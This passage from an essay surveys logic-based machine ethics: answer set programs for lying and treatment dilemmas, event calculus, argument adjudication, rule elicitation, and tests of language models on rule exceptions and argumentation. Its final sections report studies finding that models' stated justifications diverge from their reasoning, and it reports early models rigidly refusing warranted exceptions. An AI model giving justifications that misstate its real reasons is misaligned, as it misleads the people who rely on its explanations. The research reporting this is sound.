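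A program may have no stable model, just as an argumentation framework may have no stable extension. A program containing the rule "p :- not p" has none unless another rule establishes p. Programmers use this to write constraints. For example, ":- dead, breathing" rejects any model in which somebody is both, and is shorthand for a rule that, like "p :- not p", defeats itself in that case.

### Lies, cures and broken duties

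Kant held that one must tell the truth even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. Benjamin Constant replied that one owes the truth only to people who deserve it. *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia, 2007) presents answer set programs for both positions and for a third, attributed to Aristotle.

The Aristotelian program chooses the action whose worst consequence is least bad. If it encodes only that lying and murder are both bad, half of its stable models contain the lie and half the truth, so somebody has to add that a lie is better than a murder. The Kantian program needs no such ranking. It applies Kant's test of universal law, with a constraint that rejects any world in which nobody can be trusted. It therefore requires me to tell the truth, even though my friend dies as a result.

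In Constant's program, people do not deserve the truth if telling it leads to something worse than a lie. Every stable model then contains the lie, and Ganascia points out that nobody had to state that lying is better than denouncing a friend. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the preference is built into the form of the rule. In the Aristotelian program, murder counts as worse than lying and lying as worse than murder, because nobody has marked either as better. Given the same values, Constant's rule gets its answer by checking only the first comparison.

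*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) separates facts from ethics. Its program has four parts, which work out what happens, what caused it, which events are good, and which actions are right. A designer can replace one part and keep the rest.

Their example is a doctor with three experimental treatments. Out of 100 patients, Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. The rest are unchanged. But 30 of Gamma's cures depend on organs from the patients it kills. If curing is good and killing is bad, the principles permit these treatments:

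| Principle | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| no purely harmful actions | yes | yes | yes |
| least bad worst consequence | yes | no | no |
| benefits at least equal costs | no | yes | yes |
| act utilitarianism | no | no | yes |
| rule utilitarianism | yes | yes | yes |
| ban on killing | no | no | no |
| Kant's ban on using people merely as means | no | no | no |
| doctrine of double effect | no | yes | no |

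The *doctrine of double effect* permits some actions with bad effects, but not if the bad effect is a means to the good one or outweighs it. It rejects Gamma because the deaths supply the organs, and Alpha because it kills more people than it cures.

Some of these verdicts depend more on the encoding than on the theory. The Kantian rule forbids any action that affects people in a way that is not its aim, and unchanged patients count as affected, so it would forbid a harmless drug that cured 99 patients and did nothing for the hundredth. Berreby and colleagues also try defining the good as respect for the right to life. Act utilitarianism then permits only Alpha, because every event that involves people without violating that right counts as good, and an unchanged patient adds as much to the score as a cured one. Alpha scores 15 + 65 − 20 = 60, Beta 50 and Gamma 40.

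Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, represent duties as constraints. A duty to do something rejects every model in which the agent does not do it, but never itself leads to the conclusion that the agent does it. They let a duty lapse once the agent has broken it, which gives this version of Chisholm's puzzle for the robot:

```
calls :- not -calls, not calls.
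:- -calls, not -says.
:- calls, not says.
```

The first line is the duty not to call, which no longer applies if the robot calls. The other lines require the robot to say that it called if and only if it did. If we add the fact that the robot called and leave open whether it says so, the program has only one stable model, in which the robot says that it called.

The problem arises earlier, while the robot is still deciding whether to call. If the solver may choose, there are two stable models, one in which the robot neither calls nor says so and one in which it does both. Gupta and colleagues report the same pair for their own version of the puzzle. The duty not to call rules out neither model, because breaking the duty is enough to cancel it. Their longer example, about returning a borrowed car, avoids this problem because only particular circumstances, such as a wreck, cancel the duty.

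Dyoub and colleagues report that Marek Sergot also modelled the case of Hal, Carla and the insulin in answer set programming, replacing the value-based arguments with conditional commands that have exceptions. They report that he thought the argumentation version does not work well and does not scale. The first criticism has some force, since one verdict in that version depended on an unexplained one-way attack.

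### What stays the same

A plain argument graph does not represent time. If the patient falls at two o'clock and the robot switches on a light five minutes later, she is still on the floor, but this does not follow in classical logic without a premise that switching on a light leaves a person's position unchanged. The *frame problem* is the difficulty of specifying everything that an action leaves unchanged. With 50 actions and 100 properties, there are 5,000 pairs, and in nearly all of them the action does not affect the property.

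The *event calculus*, which Robert Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986, solves this with a default. The designer lists which events start and end which *fluents*, meaning properties that can change over time. One rule then covers everything that persists:

```
holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), not clipped(F,T).
```

A fluent is "clipped" when an event ends it. The robot concludes that the patient is still on the floor at a quarter past two, but withdraws that conclusion if it learns that a neighbour helped her up at ten past.

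In the *situation calculus* of McCarthy and Hayes, a situation is the result of a sequence of actions. Reiter showed how to handle the frame problem in this calculus with one classical equivalence for each fluent. For example, the patient is on the floor after an action if and only if the action was a fall, or she was already on the floor and the action did not get her up. This approach is monotonic, but the designer has to know every action that matters. A designer who discovers that the patient can use a hoist has to rewrite the equivalence.

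The situation calculus makes it easy to compare what would happen if the robot called with what would happen if it didn't, because each sequence of actions has its own situation. Limarga, Pagnucco and colleagues (2020), in *Non-monotonic Reasoning for Machine Ethics with Situation Calculus*, combine the calculus with answer set programming. They apply consequentialist and duty-based ethics to scenarios with self-driving cars and social robots, and the two ethical theories give different verdicts.

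### Who caused what

Checking whether an outcome would have happened without somebody is a natural but fallible test of whether they caused it. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) discusses a standard counterexample, in which Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle that Billy would have shattered with his if she hadn't. Suzy caused the bottle to break, although it would have broken without her.

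With the event calculus, one can trace what actually happened. An event causes the fluents it starts, and a fluent causes the events that needed it and occurred. These causes form chains. The chain here includes Suzy's throw but no throw by Billy, because he never threw.

Prevention is harder to define because it concerns something that did not happen. They define one event as preventing another if the first removes something the second needed, everything else the second needed was in place, and the second does not occur.

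They apply this to the trolley problem, with five workmen on the main track, one person on the side track and an onlooker whom the agent could push in front of the train. If the agent pushes the onlooker, the fatal crash is the means of saving the five, which the doctrine of double effect forbids. Throwing the switch also saves the five, but the death on the side track plays no part in saving them, so the program throws the switch.

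However, the program must choose one of the two actions and cannot do nothing. The rules classify only actions as impermissible, so they would not prohibit the care robot from staying silent while the patient lay on the floor. Berreby and colleagues accept that people can be responsible for failing to rescue someone, but for the rules to cover silence, a designer would have to enter it as an action with its own effects.

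The model of the train is also faulty, because the printed solution puts the train on both tracks one step after the switch. The train stops heading for the five only because its movement along the side track takes precedence. A constraint against being in two places at once would have exposed this fault by leaving the program with no stable model.

### Arguments about time

In *A Unified Argumentation-Based Framework for Knowledge Qualification*, Michael and Kakas treat persistence as an ordinary argument. For example, if a woman was on the floor a moment ago, that is an argument that she is still there. An argument from a known cause, such as a neighbour helping her up, outranks this one. Earlier argumentation systems had handled parts of the frame problem. Michael and Kakas put the priorities between arguments into the description of the case, so a designer can change them for things that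 do not persist, such as noises.

The main interest is in explaining surprising observations. For example, somebody shoots at Fred, a turkey, with a loaded gun. The noise should make Tweety, a nearby bird, take off, but a little later Tweety is not flying. Perhaps Tweety has landed, was not startled, was shot too, or is a penguin. The gun may also have become unloaded, in which case there was no noise and Fred is alive. The system can rank these explanations with a second set of priorities. If these make it more plausible that a noise failed to startle a bird than that a gun unloaded itself, the system concludes that Fred is dead.

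The care robot would need this kind of reasoning if the alarm sounded at two and a camera showed the patient in bed ten minutes later. She may have fallen, hit her head and got back into bed, or she may not have fallen at all.

The priorities can have odd effects. Persistence outranks general facts about the world, which outrank causal rules. An animal that can fly therefore remains able to fly after being shot, and since it is a general fact that dead animals cannot fly, the shot does not kill it. Michael and Kakas note that Fred would have survived for this reason if he had been able to fly, and they suggest making shooting an exception. Without that change, the explanation that somebody shot Tweety also fails.

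### Adjudicating conflicting reports

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, work with a family of logics that can express beliefs and obligations as well as events. Their *adjudicator* is a program that receives conflicting reports from other machines and decides how strongly to believe a statement. There are four levels:

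1. At least one other agent believes it.
2. It is also more reasonable to believe it than to withhold judgment.
3. It is also more reasonable to believe it than to believe the opposite.
4. Every agent believes it.

Other things being equal, one attitude is more reasonable than another if more agents hold it.

In their example, a military squad is considering destroying a former hospital. Attackers may be using it to prepare an assault on civilians, but civilians may also be inside. The adjudicator applies the doctrine of double effect, and the only condition in doubt is whether the net benefit is large enough. In the event calculus, this benefit is the total future value of the fluents that the explosion starts, minus that of the fluents it ends. For simplicity, the example treats the condition as met only if attackers are inside and civilians are not.

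| Latest report | Is the condition met? | Adjudicator's belief that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| high-altitude drone: nobody is inside | no | level 3 |
| faulty low-altitude drone: someone is both inside and not inside | undecided | level 2 |
| radar: two people are assembling a weapon | yes | level 1 |
| repaired low-altitude drone: they are civilians with a car engine | no | level 3 |

The last report replaces the faulty one, and the adjudicator concludes that the squad may not destroy the building. The theorem prover took three to four seconds to process each report.

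The second row does not fit the definitions. At that point, one agent believes the condition is not met, one is undecided and none believes that it is met. The belief is therefore only at level 1 if "more reasonable" requires strictly more agents, or at level 3 if a tie is enough.

Bringsjord and colleagues reject Dung's approach because it ignores the internal structure of arguments. They also object to ASPIC+, because its defeasible rules only create a presumption, while they want a machine to be able to check every inference. This objection is weak, since a program can easily check whether an argument applies its rules correctly. The adjudicator's levels only count how many agents hold each view, although Bringsjord and colleagues say that it weighs the agents' arguments.

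Counting how many machines believe each statement can lead to a contradiction in Bringsjord and colleagues' own example, where everybody inside is either an attacker or a civilian. After the last report, two of the three machines believe that somebody is inside, two believe that there are no attackers inside, and two believe that there are no civilians inside. If the adjudicator applied its levels to each statement, it would believe all three at level 3. Economists and philosophers have proved general theorems about such failures. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that the theorems do not apply to them because their agents supply arguments, but the levels do not depend on those arguments.

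The final verdict also relies on the high-altitude drone, which reported an empty building and was apparently wrong. In ASPIC+, the repaired drone's report would attack both other reports, since it detected people inside and identified the supposed weapon as an engine. If those attacks succeeded, the squad would reach the same verdict from one consistent account of who is in the building. But someone would first have to decide that a drone at the window is more reliable than through-wall radar.

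## Where the rules and arguments come from

Suppose the care robot's alarm sounds while the patient's daughter is visiting and asleep in the next room. A person would knock on her door, but the robot telephones her because no rule connects her visit with d2, so nothing attacks the argument for calling.

A missing priority is detectable because it leaves the robot with two extensions or an empty one, and a theorem prover can find a contradiction. With a missing exception, the robot reaches a confident verdict that looks just like a correct one. No semantics, ranking or probability can fix this, because an exception can't attack an argument unless someone has written it down. This is the most serious practical objection to using any of these logics in a complex environment. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) agree in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* that the need for hand-crafted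 knowledge has often limited the practical use of argumentation.

### Asking the experts

Gorgias, an argumentation system available free online since 2003, is one of the most developed attempts to get rules from people who know a subject but not the system's logic. In the method described in *GORGIAS* (Kakas, Moraitis and Spanoudakis, 2018), an expert lists the options, describes scenarios and says which options are best in each. A tool called Gorgias-B then turns these statements into rules and priorities.

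Their example is a shopping assistant that can buy lamb, pork, chicken or fish. The user prefers whatever is cheap, usually pork or chicken. Of those two, the user prefers pork in winter and locally produced chicken at any time of year. If it is winter and the chicken is local, these preferences conflict, and the user has to say which takes priority.

The right choice when several conditions hold together may not follow from the right choice for each condition alone. One user wants lamb on special occasions and chicken when feeling unwell, but fish when unwell on a special occasion. Kakas and colleagues therefore have the expert judge combinations separately. Ten conditions that can all hold at once have 1,013 combinations of two or more. Most of these will cause no conflict, and the method directs the expert to the ones that do. But it can only combine conditions that somebody has already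 named. It could prompt a designer to consider a patient who has fallen and wants privacy, but it would miss a daughter asleep in the next room if nobody had listed that condition.

In a narrow field, laws and official procedures already name many of the relevant conditions, whereas no written procedure covers everything that can happen in a house. Kakas and colleagues were working in such narrow fields, on an assistant that helps an eye clinic decide which patients to see first and on systems that control access to medical records. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023) lists four applications designed for the Netherlands Police, including one that handles reports of online trade fraud.

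### Learning from judged cases

People often find it easier to judge a case than to state the rule behind their judgment. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a robot for elderly care that learns its priorities from such judgments. Ethicists compare two actions at a time, using only cases where they agree. Each action gets a score from −2 to 2 on each of seven duties, depending on how far it satisfies or violates that duty.

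A learning program then searches for a principle that fits all the judgments. The principle consists of clauses, each of which sets a minimum for how well the preferred action must satisfy each duty compared with the other action. The program starts with minimums so low that any action would count as better than any other, then raises some of them until the principle covers every preference the ethicists accepted and none they rejected.

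In one example, the patient has refused her medicine after a reminder. These are the scores for the duties that matter most:

| Action | Stay ready for work | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warn her that the robot will tell someone | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| tell someone now | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| look for another task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| charge the battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

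Under one of the ten learned clauses, one action is preferable to another if it is at least 1 point better at preventing harm, is at most 2 points worse at doing good, and meets two other conditions. Warning the patient is therefore preferable to looking for another task. It is also preferable to telling someone now, because it respects her autonomy more. This is closer to Ross's view of duties than a fixed ranking is, because the weight of one duty against another depends on how much of each is at stake.

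The original robot could not explain its choices, so Liao and colleagues added assumption-based arguments. The argument for each action assumes that its consequences are acceptable. The consequences of another action, together with a clause, can support an argument against that assumption. In the example, nothing attacks the argument for giving a warning, and the robot can say that it isn't charging its battery because a warning prevents more harm.

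However, the arguments don't quite match the principle. Liao and colleagues normally build no argument for an action that satisfies no duty, because they consider such actions less preferable from the start. Doing nothing scores 0 on every duty, so it would have no argument. But under the clause just described, doing nothing is preferable to charging the battery, which scores −1 on preventing harm.

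The explanation also gives the clause but not the reason for it. If the daughter asks why preventing harm gets so much weight, the true answer is that ethicists judged certain cases that way, but the system does not record which cases led to which clause. Liao and colleagues leave this for later work.

Learning from cases, as the simulated agent on the bridge also did, works well for setting priorities but poorly for finding unforeseen exceptions. This robot represents its situation as ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether its battery is low. None of them covers a sleeping visitor, so her presence cannot affect the scores.

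### Exceptions that nobody listed

Language models learn from vast amounts of text about ordinary life, so they might supply the exceptions that designers miss, but early models were bad at this. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tested them on 148 short cases about breaking a rule, such as whether a diabetic who urgently needs sugar may skip the queue (most people say yes). OpenAI's InstructGPT nearly always erred by sticking to the rule. In 79% of its explanations, it quoted the rule without addressing what was unusual about the case.

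Jin and colleagues improved the model's accuracy by first asking it what the rule was for and who would gain or lose if someone broke it. Accuracy reached only 66%, compared with the 61% that forbidding every exception would have scored.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, develop the idea behind those questions. They regard a rule as a cheap substitute for an agreement that the affected people would reach if they could bargain. A machine should normally follow the rule, but simulate the bargaining when that is worth the effort. Formally, it chooses the method $m$ that gives

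$$\max_m \; E\Big[\prod_i \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\Big],$$

where $x_m$ is the arrangement that the method leads to, $\Delta u_i$ is what person $i$ gains from it, and $C$ is the cost of using the method. Exceptions then follow from people's interests, and nobody has to list them. But the machine still has to notice that a case is unusual before it has any reason to stop following the rule.

Models have improved a great deal since 2022. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested 12 models, none of them the strongest available, on 107 scenarios from medicine, law, finance and national security. Some involved recognized exceptions, such as a doctor's permission to withhold information that would seriously harm the patient. The models recommended the appropriate action 95.9% of the time. They rarely made mistakes about exceptions, but when they did, they more often missed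 a real exception than invented one. However, these exceptions all come from published professional standards, so the results are weaker evidence of how models handle situations that no code of practice covers.

Exceptions to exceptions have caused more trouble. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B", which have the same structure as reinstatement. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 cases about a made-up spacecraft law wrong, and it got them wrong again in all 70 repeat trials. By April most of these errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed, so passing a test in March does not guarantee the same behaviour in April. In *RuleWeaver* (2026), a test with up to 200 rules, models sometimes overlooked a necessary rule or applied an exception backwards.

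Simpson and colleagues, whose company makes such a system, have a language model write the rules once and a conventional solver apply them. Their system agreed with the formal rules in all 225 of their test scenarios, as expected of a program that executes those rules. It also outperformed three leading models on 949 cases from an independent legal benchmark. People can test written rules before relying on them, but if the language model leaves out an exception, the solver will never apply it.

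### Arguments from a model, verdicts from a formula

A language model can also supply new arguments for each case. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, ask a model for one argument supporting a claim and one attacking it. The model rates each argument between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula combines the ratings. If the claim starts at $v_0$, the support has strength $s$ and the attack has strength $a$, the claim ends at

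$$
\begin{cases}
v_0 + (1 - v_0)(s - a) & \text{if } s \ge a,\\
v_0 - v_0\,(a - s) & \text{if } a > s.
\end{cases}
$$

The system accepts the claim if its final strength is above 0.5. Suppose the claim that the care robot ought to call starts at a neutral 0.5, and has a supporting argument of strength 0.8 and an attacking argument of strength 0.6. Its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the robot should call. In a deeper version, each of the two arguments has its own supporter and attacker, which adjust its strength before it affects the claim.

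Freedman and colleagues tested this on factual claims, half of them true, using seven models from 2023 and 2024. Averaging their results over the models gives these accuracies:

| Method | Common misconceptions | Multi-step questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask directly | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| ask for step-by-step reasoning | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| ask how confident the model is | 72% | 65% | 59% |
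| arguments, neutral start | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| arguments, starting from the model's confidence | 74% | 66% | 58% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as the alternatives and also explains its answers. This is true only of the version in the last row, where the claim's starting score is the model's confidence in it. When the answer depends only on the arguments, accuracy is 5 to 6 points lower than when the model is asked directly. Adding arguments to the model's confidence improves accuracy by less than one point on average. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from that starting score, which the arguments do not explain.

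The method lets people correct a decision. Freedman and colleagues prove that strengthening an argument in favour of a claim never lowers the claim's final strength. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument rated 0.9. A user who spotted the fallacy lowered the rating to 0.5, and the verdict changed. But the correction changes only this graph, and the model may produce the same bad argument next time.

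### Whether the graph is an explanation

Supporters of argumentation often say that it makes decisions explainable, and Freedman and colleagues call their explanations faithful. They are right in the sense that the formula computes the verdict from the graph alone, so the graph shows exactly why the verdict follows from the arguments and numbers supplied.

It does not show that the arguments are complete. In the experiments, the claim gets at most one attacker, so if the model generates the objection that the call would disturb the patient's privacy, it cannot add a second objection that the daughter is in the next room. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several language models, which might catch more objections, but models trained on similar text may miss the same ones.

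The graph also does not show that the arguments are the model's real reasons. It does not show why the model rated one argument at 0.9, or whether the model would have reached the same view without the arguments. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found a gap of this kind between actions and stated reasons. Nearly all the recommended actions were appropriate, but only 46.1% of the answers cited the relevant professional framework. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that some models justify their choices with more sophisticated moral principles than the choices reflect.

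Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested whether models can defend their moral arguments. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas with no clear answer. For each verdict, another model identified which of Walton's argument schemes the answer used and asked the matching critical questions. Two models then judged the defence. Where the model's reasoning before its verdict was available, they tested it in the same way.

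The defences failed on at least one criterion in 18.2% of evaluations. The rate ranged from 1.0% for GPT-5.4 to 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were also the two judges. The models rarely contradicted themselves. When a defence failed, it was usually because the model hedged or weakened its claim under questioning. This may not be a fault, since a defeasible reasoner ought to weaken a conclusion when it meets a good objection. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring cannot separate justified concessions from evasion.

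Their comparison of models' reasoning with the justifications given to readers is more relevant to explanation. Models defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than their justifications. The reasoning and the justification used different argument schemes in 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but 16% of the justifications. Some of this may be noise, because a single model classified all the arguments. Even so, someone who read only the justifications would think the models gave more weight to consequences than their reasoning suggests. The reasoning may also be an unreliable record of how a model decided.

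Training models to argue better could make the problem worse, because it may reward arguments for sounding good. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote competing moral arguments about dilemmas from novels and was rewarded according to its own judgments of them. This made models "decisive but pliable", in the words of the paper's subtitle.

A graph can still help someone who knows more than the machine. In an example from Vasileiou and colleagues, a system recommends a drug because it treats the patient's condition. Because the system's reasons are laid out, a doctor can see what is missing and adds that this patient cannot safely take the drug. The system then recomputes its verdict and may recommend something else. Vasileiou and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether checking and correcting such arguments takes longer than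 making the decision without them. The care robot has nobody to check its graph at night, when the patient may be on the floor.
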